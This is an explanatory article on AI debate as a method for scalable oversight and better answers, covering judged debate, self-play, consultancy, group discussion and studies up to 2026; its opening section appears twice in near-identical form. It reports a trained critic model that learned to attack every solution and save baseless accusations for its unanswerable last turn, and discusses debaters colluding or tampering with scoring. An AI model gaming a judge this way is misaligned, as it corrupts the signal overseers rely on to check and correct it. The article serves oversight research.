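# AI debate: whether models should debate each other or themselves, and how to score facts, logic and analysis

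## What an AI debate is and what a judge can score in it

An AI debate is an exchange of arguments over a question between large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A judge, a vote or the model itself settles the answer. The idea predates these chatbots. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to train systems whose work they could not check on their own. Since 2023, a fast-growing body of research has instead used debate to get better answers from existing models. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate among AI agents: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although its last search ran in July of that year.

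Anyone who sets up an AI debate has to choose who argues with whom and what the judge gives credit for. Results are hard to compare across papers because researchers use the word "debate" for at least five arrangements.

### Five arrangements with one name

In a judged debate, two debaters argue and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person or another model and usually knows less than the debaters. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web announcement of the original proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a typical version in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Two models read an article, and each defends one of two possible answers to a question. The judge never sees the article, only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote, which a tool checks against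 the original. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.

A group discussion needs no judge. Several models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. If they still disagree after a few rounds, a vote decides the answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a school math problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. One copy of the model reaches 225 by trial and error. The other calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy corrects its number of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In the next round, it also answers 595.

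Judged debate and group discussion differ in how the exchange ends. Who takes part is a separate choice.

Self-play debate is a judged debate between two copies of one model, in which each copy receives a reward for winning. (A reward is a number that training pushes the model to increase.) In an example from Irving and colleagues, two copies debate where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, they argue about passports, and the copy that convinces the human judge gets the reward. Kenton and colleagues mostly used Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, for both debaters, but they rewarded neither, so their debates were not self-play in this sense. They name self-play training as future work.

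In a cross-model debate, separately trained models argue before a judge or take part in a group discussion. One experiment in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives the same task to five open models from five developers: Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. Some debates fall between this kind and a debate among copies of one model. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) compares committees of one model with committees of GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, all from one OpenAI family. These are different models, but they presumably have more of their training in common than Llama and Qwen do, so a result from such a committee is weak evidence about debates between models from different developers.

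An internal debate takes place within one model's response. Reasoning models write a long working text, called the reasoning trace, before they answer, and this trace can contain opposing views. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its trace for an organic chemistry problem includes an objection to the preceding reasoning: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." Nobody had instructed the model to debate itself. On the same problem, DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, produced no such disagreement and got the answer wrong. *DialogueReason* (2025) describes a more deliberate kind of internal debate, in which one model writes a dialogue between explicit roles. These can include a role for finding counterexamples.

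Papers call all of these debate. Motger and colleagues looked for an accepted definition and found none. In one definition they quote, from Du and colleagues, the participants work towards a common final answer. A second does not require consensus, and a third, from Liang and colleagues, describes a "tit for tat" exchange under a judge. Their own review excludes a single model's reflection on its own output, so most of what this section has called internal debate would not count as debate there.

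## What an AI debate is and what a judge can score in it

An AI debate is an exchange of arguments about a question between large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A judge, a vote or the model itself settles the answer. Before these chatbots existed, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to train systems whose work they could not check on their own. Since 2023, a fast-growing body of research has instead used debate to get better answers from existing models. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate among AI agents: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, even though the last search ran in July of that year.

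Anyone who sets up an AI debate has to choose who argues with whom and what the judge gives credit for. The results of these choices are hard to compare across papers because researchers use "debate" to mean at least five different arrangements.

### Five arrangements with one name

In a judged debate, two debaters argue and a judge decides. The judge may be a person or another model and usually knows less than the debaters. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web announcement of the original proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a typical version. Two models read an article, and each defends one of two possible answers to a question. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote from the article, and a tool confirms that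 the quotations are genuine. The judge then picks an answer, and judge accuracy is the share of debates in which that answer is correct.

A group discussion needs no judge. Several models answer the same question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. If they still disagree after a few rounds, a vote settles the result. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a school problem in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there in total? One copy of the model uses trial and error and wrongly answers 225. The other works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which makes 595 gems. After reading both solutions, the first copy corrects its number of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong, and changes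 its answer to 560. In the next round, it also answers 595.

Judged debate and group discussion differ in how the exchange ends. Who takes part is a separate choice.

Self-play debate is a judged debate between two copies of one model, in which each copy receives a reward for winning. A reward is a number that the model is trained to increase. In Irving and colleagues' example, the copies debate where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, they argue about passports, and the copy that convinces the human judge receives the reward. Kenton and colleagues mostly used Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, for both debaters, but this was not self-play in this sense because they rewarded neither debater. They name self-play training as future work.

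In a cross-model debate, models that developers trained separately argue before a judge or take part in a group discussion. One experiment in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives the same task to five open models from five developers: Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. The distinction between cross-model debate and debate among copies of one model is not always clear. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) covers committees of one model and also committees of GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, which belong to a single OpenAI family. Those are different models, but they presumably share more of their training than Llama and Qwen do, so a result from such a committee is weak evidence about separately trained models.

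An internal debate takes place within one model's response. Reasoning models write a long working text, the reasoning trace, before they answer, and it can contain opposing views. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1's trace on an organic chemistry problem. Partway through, the trace objects to an earlier step: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." Nobody had instructed DeepSeek-R1 to stage an argument. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, worked through the same problem without any disagreement and got the answer wrong. *DialogueReason* (2025) describes a more deliberate kind of internal debate, in which one model writes a dialogue between explicit roles, which can include one for finding counterexamples.

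Papers use "debate" for all of these. Motger and colleagues looked for an accepted definition and found none. They quote one from Du and colleagues in which the participants work towards a common final answer. A second team does not require consensus, and a third, Liang and colleagues, describes an exchange in a state of "tit for tat" under a judge. Motger and colleagues' review of 141 studies leaves out internal debate because it excludes a single model's reflection on its own output.

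Specialists classify the same debate system in different ways. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Liang and colleagues' system as one in which two models take opposing sides and a third acts as judge. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also classes it as adversarial debate with a judge, but warns that it uses "debate" to mean models seeing one another's answers and revising their own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites Liang and colleagues as an example of round-robin discussion with majority voting. A finding that "debate works" or "debate fails" therefore means little unless readers know which arrangement the researchers tested. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen design decisions behind any such system and consider comparisons between studies unreliable when those decisions are not stated.

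### What people want from a debate

The confusing names for AI debate cover two different purposes. According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), researchers first proposed debate for oversight and later used it to help models reach better answers by exchanging their reasoning.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a supervisor oversee a system that is better at the task than the supervisor is, and to keep working as the system improves. Experiments imitate this situation by pairing a strong debater with a weaker judge. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles on its own, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. Researchers hope that hearing the arguments lets the judge recognise whether an answer is right, even when it could not have worked out the answer itself.

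A debate meant only to produce a better answer doesn't need a weak judge. The participants can be equals, and the test is whether their final answer beats what the same models would have produced without talking to each other. An adversarial format does not by itself show whether a debate has this purpose. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sorts methods into collaborative and adversarial, and treats the adversarial ones as a way to prevent groupthink, which is a concern about answer quality. Liang and colleagues' system has opponents and a judge, but the result *Agentic Large Language Models* highlights is that GPT-3.5 with debate could outperform GPT-4 without it on a hard benchmark.

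Higher accuracy after a discussion among equally capable models is not evidence that a weaker judge could catch a strong model arguing for a wrong answer. A debate may also be useful for oversight even if the debaters already knew the answer and learn nothing from it.

Whatever its purpose, a debate can be used either to settle a single question or, as one of thousands, to train a model. In the training scheme Irving and colleagues proposed, debates supply the reward, and the trained model can then answer without debating. Most experiments with language models have tested something more modest. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to models but trained none of the debaters. They used judge accuracy in single debates as a proxy for how good a training signal the judge would give. They acknowledge the gap between the two, since the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to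 debaters that have been fully trained on the judge's decisions.

Training can also serve the other purpose. Pulici and colleagues train small models for a group discussion, some to generate answers and others to criticise them. A critic's training signal depends on how far it improves on the generators' average accuracy. The problems are mathematical, and software rather than a weak judge checks the answers.

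### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Comparing debate with consultancy tests whether an opponent helps. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this situation is ordinary. A person acts as the judge in a consultancy when they read a chatbot's answer, ask a follow-up question or two and decide whether to accept it.

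The term comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The experts were people with access to a passage that the judge had not read, and the judge had to answer hard questions about it. The consultant argued for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. Judges reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after consultancies. A comparison of human with AI debaters also suggested that more skilled arguers make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. That is the pattern one would fear, because a better advocate for a wrong answer is more likely to mislead the judge when nobody is there to object.

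However, the coin toss puts consultancy at a disadvantage. A consultant who must defend a falsehood about half the time is a poor model of an assistant that tries to be right, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They defend the design as a simulation of the worst case, in which human feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They also ran a milder version, open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer. Even there, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen rightly or wrongly.

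Elasky and colleagues remove forced advocacy from the debate as well. In their format, a proposer offers a solution and argues for it, and a critic examines it and may agree. The judge decides whether the solution is correct instead of choosing between two rival answers. If debate outperforms consultancy, the meaning of that result therefore depends on who had to defend which answer.

### Facts, logic and analysis

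A judge in these experiments normally gives a single verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing", which combines accuracy and relevance. A single verdict may be enough to decide a question, but it is limited as feedback because it doesn't show whether the loser had the numbers wrong or reasoned badly from the right ones.

Fact quality is how far the factual claims in an argument are true, supported and not misleadingly selected. Selection matters because a debater can mislead using only true claims, for instance by citing the one good year in a bad decade.

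An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not the premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if all toasters were made of gold, and everything made of gold were a time-travel device, then toasters would be time-travel devices. This argument is valid even though both premises are false. The entry also gives an invalid argument in which every statement is true: all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resided there, therefore he was a pope. The conclusion doesn't follow, because Swiss Guards also live at the Vatican and aren't popes.

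A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is always true. An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, as the pope example does, so a judge who finds a flaw in a debater's reasoning has not shown that the debater's answer is wrong.

Much of what debaters say falls outside this scheme. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* reserves "valid" and "invalid" for deductive arguments, which are meant to guarantee their conclusions. Inductive arguments are meant only to show that the evidence gives some grounds for the conclusion. For example, three clinical trials that find a drug effective do not prove that it works, but a debater who cites them makes no logical error unless she presents the conclusion as certain.

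Analysis is how well a debater weighs the points on both sides, answers objections, and draws a conclusion no stronger than the evidence allows. It takes the most judgement to score, and at least one system that scores facts and logic separately leaves it out. *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores the authenticity of a debater's facts, the validity of the logic, emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance. A debater could do well on all six without weighing the opponent's best point.

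### A sample debate about two screening tests

A small invented case shows how the criteria come apart. A health service wants to screen 10,000 people for a disease and has two tests to choose from. Both debaters and the judge hold the same data sheet. According to the sheet, 1% of people have the disease, which makes 100 sick people and 9,900 healthy ones, and the tests perform as follows:

| | Test A | Test B |
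|---|---|---|
| Share of cases found | 90% | 95% |
| Share of healthy people who get a false alarm | 3% | 8% |

Ada, one of the debaters, argues for test B: "Test B finds 95% of cases and test A finds 90%, so a positive result from B is more trustworthy."

Ben argues for test A: "Test A gives false alarms to 2% of healthy people and test B to 8%, so among 9,900 healthy people B gives 594 more false alarms."

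Ada's facts are right, since both her percentages match the sheet. She leaves out test B's false alarms, though, and a strict scorer might mark her down for that. Ben has one figure wrong, since the sheet lists test A's false alarms at 3%.

The two change places when the judge scores whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and Ben does better. Ada's premises are about how many sick people a test catches, but her conclusion is about how far to believe a positive result, which also depends on how many healthy people test positive. A test that came back positive for everyone would catch 100% of cases, yet a positive result would give the patient no information. Ben's conclusion does follow from his premises. If his two percentages were true, test B would give 792 false alarms and test A 198, a difference of exactly 594. His number is wrong only because his percentage for test A is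 wrong. With the correct 3%, the difference is 495.

Neither argument is sound, so a judge who scored only soundness would fail both Ada and Ben. The score wouldn't show that Ben needs to look up a number while Ada needs to rethink what her numbers mean.

The result is different again for analysis, where both debaters fall short. Neither discusses how many false alarms a health service should accept to find one more case. The choice between the tests depends on this, because test B misses fewer sick people but test A gives fewer healthy people a false alarm.

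## One model debating a copy of itself before a judge

In the self-play debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, Ada and Ben from the screening example would be two copies of one model. Every debate would train that model to make whatever arguments win, which only helps if the winning arguments are usually true.

### The rules of the game

A debate has five steps:

1. Both copies read the question.
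2. Each copy states an answer. The copies choose freely and may give the same answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, for example 1 point against −1. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

The vacation debate shows why the exchange can be short. The copy that proposed Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other copy replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If the first copy switched from Alaska to Hawaii, it would lose, because switching would concede that Bali was better than Alaska.

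The possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move was good, but can watch two equally strong players finish the game and count the score. If both played well, that one game is evidence about all the games they could have played, since a player with a better option would have taken it.

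### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues make the comparison precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The more turns they get, the harder the questions q that the judge can decide:

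| Help for the judge | When the answer is "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P |
| One adviser, who states x | Some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | Some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, with a number of turns that can grow polynomially with the question | "Some" and "every" alternate, once per turn | PSPACE |

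One adviser is enough when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number may take a very long time, but once an adviser names them, the judge only has to multiply. An adviser can't give such an easily checked proof that White wins a Go position, because the proof would have to cover every possible reply by Black. An opposing adviser solves this by choosing Black's strongest reply.

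PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe it is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved this.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 173 primes between 1 and 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if her two figures add up to 173, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, only one number is left, and the judge tests it. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no wrong figure to pick. The same method needs only 100 rounds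 for a range of about 10³⁰ numbers.

Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since real debaters have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes. The method also has trouble with random processes. When debaters predict a process with some randomness at every step, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that each look plausible but are almost impossible as a sequence. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

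### Why honesty is supposed to win

The case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep every new statement consistent with facts that the opponent also knows, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels. Two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels the debaters chose. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

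In those debates, the liar had to name its digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest program won only 59.7% of the four-pixel games. This supports requiring debaters to commit to an answer first. The experiment is weak evidence about arguments in words, though, because debaters can write false sentences but could only reveal genuine pixels.

The judge must also be able to settle the point on which the debate ends. In the screening example, the judge can easily settle Ben's claim about 594 extra false alarms, because Ada can trace the number to his figure of 2% and the judge only has to check one cell of the data sheet. The choice between the tests is harder, because the judge has to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debate following one line of argument may suit such questions badly. A debater can summarise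 all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are not sure this works when the considerations don't simply add up. Judges may also favour conclusions they already believe, and some arguments are so long that neither debater can find the flaw.

Even if honesty is the best strategy, the models still have to learn it in training. Irving and colleagues hope that both copies are honest in every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. They describe how training could instead go in circles, with both copies becoming honest, losing their skill at exposing lies because they no longer need it, and then one lying again and winning for a while. Practice against older versions of the model sometimes prevents this. Real training only gets close to the best strategy, and Irving and colleagues have no firm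 argument that a debater close to the best strategy is also close to honest.

### What a copy adds, and whether copies would collude

A debater that is much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Using a copy avoids this, because both debaters have the same skills and knowledge. The copies also improve together, so they stay evenly matched. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each copy read the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) from the other's earlier turns. A copy could then easily discover a deliberate lie, although it would still have to convince the judge.

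Copies are equal in ability, but speaking first or last may give one an advantage. Irving and colleagues propose having both speak at the same time, or debating each question twice with the order swapped. A copy also has the same blind spots as the original, which is one reason to consider debates between different models.

A common-sense objection is that two copies of one model might collude. If both can recognize that an answer is false, they could both fail to point it out. Irving and colleagues rely on the zero-sum reward to prevent this, because one copy can gain only at the other's expense. They also considered rewarding both copies for honesty, but nobody has a definition of honesty that could be built into the reward, so the copies could earn it by telling lies that sound consistent.

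The average reward alone would not reveal collusion. Two copies that never expose each other's lies each win about half of their debates and average 0 points, as do two honest copies. Training can still discourage collusion, because a copy that exposes the other's lie gains a point and becomes more likely to do so again. This works only if a copy sometimes tries exposing a lie during training and the judge recognises that the objection is right.

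People who collude often stay loyal because they expect to deal with each other again. Irving and colleagues argue that remembering earlier debates wouldn't change the copies' best strategy, because they have no shared profit to protect. This safeguard against collusion would fail if a debater could tamper with the software so that both copies always won.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

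Much of the early evidence on debate between language models comes from 2024 experiments with models that are now several generations old. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo each defended an assigned answer over three rounds. As in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, only the debaters could read the text, and a tool checked their quotations. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive.

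| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate closed much but not all of the gap. Human judges most often got a debate wrong because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Letting the judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to their accuracy.

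Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters of different strength, built from four models. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. So on these questions, lying does seem harder than refuting a lie.

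The genuine quotations may explain much of this. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. The debaters also differed from the judge mainly in having read the story. Almost any accurate report of the story would help a judge who hasn't read it, so this is little evidence of whether the judge could cope with an argument that is too difficult for it.

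Kenton and colleagues separated these two situations by testing debate on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout. A judge who answers the question alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

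When the article was hidden, debate beat this comparison for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Even so, all the judges did better when they could read the article themselves than when they heard a debate about it. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference.
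- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, also did worse with debate.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to follow their arguments. Debate helped these two judges only slightly or not at all. Stronger debaters improved judge accuracy somewhat, but mostly on the tasks with a hidden article.

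Debate looked better in a variant that Kenton and colleagues analysed separately, where one debater defended the answer it would have chosen itself and its opponent defended the other. When the first debater had chosen wrongly, the judge noticed far more often than when a consultant had chosen wrongly, but the judge also doubted correct choices a little more. This may still be worthwhile for training, because a judge that accepts a model's mistakes rewards the model for making them.

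### Training a model to win against itself

Unlike those two studies, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained its debaters through self-play, using Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The debates used the same kind of hidden story. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, because the original agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though consultants were right only half the time.

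After training on transcripts of earlier debates, the model debated a copy of itself. At each of its turns, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each. Training then made the model more likely to give the speech that left the judge more confident in its side at the end of the debate, whether or not that side was correct.

Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. Models trained as consultants quoted less, repeated themselves more, and did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters' methods also carried over to a new judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

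To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three forms of consultancy:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies to each other | 77% |

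Showing the judge both sides, without any rebuttal, accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. The judge was also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which the debaters could not respond to each other, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues therefore found little sign that refutation influenced the judge. This challenges the original argument for debate, which depends on one copy exposing the other's lies. However, the 8-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to refute anything well.

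### When the critic learns to attack everything

In July 2026, a small research team reported on training runs that came closer to how a developer might use debate. The questions were competition mathematics problems, and nobody assigned the answers. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, proposed a solution. Another copy criticised it, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, decided whether the solution was valid. As in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training updated only the stronger model.

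The team chose these roles because when both copies could propose an answer, they often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed with each other or argued over details that didn't matter. Making one copy a critic increases the chance that they disagree.

The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the proposer. In one, the judge rewarded solutions without hearing a critic. In the other, the reward came from the answer key, which should be the best possible signal. With the weak judge, debate training made the proposer's solutions more accurate than training without a critic did, but less accurate than training with the answer key. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, all the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

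The team ran each method only once, with a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They had also put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The gain in accuracy is therefore only an encouraging sign.

The critic, however, learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke twice, it often began by saying that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. In response, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its accuracy in this version fell sharply after about 50 training steps. The stronger judge was affected too, but more slowly.

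This behaviour follows from the payoffs. The critic gains when the judge rejects a solution and loses when the judge accepts it, whether or not the solution is correct. If it is correct, an honest critic will probably lose, while a critic that invents a serious flaw has some chance of winning and faces no penalty for inventing it. As the proposer improves, more of its solutions are correct, so an honest critic would win less often. The critic also speaks last, so the judge never hears an answer to its final accusation. Competition between the copies made the judge worse here, though it also shows that copies of one model don't have to collude.

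The proposer kept improving even while the judge rejected its correct work, probably because training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so the proposer learns to produce them. If the judge rejected everything, correct and wrong solutions would earn the same reward and the proposer would learn nothing.

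The damage matters if a developer relies on the judge's verdicts to oversee the model, but not if the developer only wants a better proposer and can ignore the verdicts once training is over. Most real tasks have no answer key, so a developer would have to keep some questions with known answers to notice that the judge was getting worse.

The team suggests either penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The penalty addresses the cause more directly, but someone still has to decide which criticisms are baseless, and a weak judge may get that wrong too. Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from having the last word, but the critic would still gain nothing from honesty. Another option is to let the critic agree with the proposer, as Elasky and colleagues do, but it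 would need a reason to agree when the solution is right. The team doesn't yet know whether such changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to find another trick.

### Does the critic need training at all?

Training both copies is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this kind of debate with a cheaper method, best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one the judge rates highest. A larger n selects more strongly for answers that the judge rates highly, much as longer training would, but the model doesn't change.

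The group applied this to both sides of a debate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, which covered programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. It also wrote 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers could strengthen the proposer alone or both sides by varying how many samples they chose from.

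Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points, but on the programming questions it made the judge more confident and the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this. Letting the proposer reply to the critic improved accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles, but reduced it on the proofs. On the proofs, giving the proposer more room to think also worked better than debate.

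Choosing the most damaging criticisms, as a stand-in for training the critic, made no measurable difference overall compared with using an ordinary critic told to find flaws. If this also holds for real training, developers could keep the critic fixed and avoid teaching it to make baseless attacks. The July 2026 runs didn't include a fixed critic, so they can't confirm this.

Arcadia Alignment's result is also inconclusive. The experiment used so few questions that it could easily miss a small benefit, and the critic had to write its objections without reasoning first. Best-of-n sampling also can't show what a model would learn over thousands of different questions, such as a trick that fools the judge every time.

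The average combines questions with different results. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic did help, mainly because it was better at finding a specific case where the solution failed. One of these questions was about a random walk. In the simplest case, a walker starts in the middle of a row of three squares and moves at random until it has visited all of them. The proposer's formula gave an average of six moves. A weak critic also calculated six, so it missed the error. A stronger critic said the answer was four, so the formula was wrong, and this fully convinced the judge.

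The formula was wrong, but so was the critic's number. The walker needs one move to reach an end. Each trip back to the middle and out again then takes two moves and has an even chance of reaching the other end, so the walker needs two trips on average. The correct answer is five moves. The judge reached the right verdict but rewarded a criticism that contained a false figure.

In a follow-up analysis, one of the researchers averaged the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms instead of selecting the most damaging one. Averaging accounted for most of the benefit of the extra criticisms. Selecting the most damaging one added very little, except on programming questions where the proposer could reply. Much of what the extra copies contributed may therefore have come from having several opinions on the same solution, which doesn't require any of them to try harder to win.

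## Copies of a model exchanging answers, compared with a simple vote

Several copies of a model may do better than one simply because there are several of them. Researchers can test this by taking a vote on the copies' first answers and comparing it with the result of the full group discussion.

### How a discussion runs

Later studies treat the group discussion of Du and colleagues as the standard version of debate. Copies of one model answer a question, revise their answers for a fixed number of rounds and then vote. Their first answers differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In each later round, every copy is instructed to use the others' answers as advice.

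Du and colleagues had three copies of a model discuss their answers over two rounds, and found this more accurate than a vote on the copies' first answers. They also found that the copies easily changed their answers to agree with one another, and sometimes all settled on a wrong one.

### Five copies on seven benchmarks

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, repeated the comparison with five copies of a small open model. Their seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday common sense (two sets) and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The discussions lasted two, three or five rounds, which gives the ranges in this table of average accuracy:

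| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Discussion, every copy reads all the others | 70.5–73.8% | 67.6–69.3% |
| Discussion, every copy reads only some others | 71.6–73.3% | 67.5–69.9% |
| Discussion through a central copy | 65.5–66.7% | 56.7–60.9% |
| Majority vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote had the highest average for both models. It also took less computation, since five copies write five answers for a vote but fifteen for a discussion with two rounds of revision.

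For Qwen, however, the vote's lead comes entirely from the arithmetic questions. The vote scored 99% on these, while the best-performing kind of discussion, two rounds in which every copy reads all the others' answers, scored 76%. Without arithmetic, both average about 73%. Discussion scored slightly higher on four benchmarks, but each has only 126 to 300 questions, so small differences mean little. It is safer to conclude only that discussion took more computation than a vote and was no more accurate.

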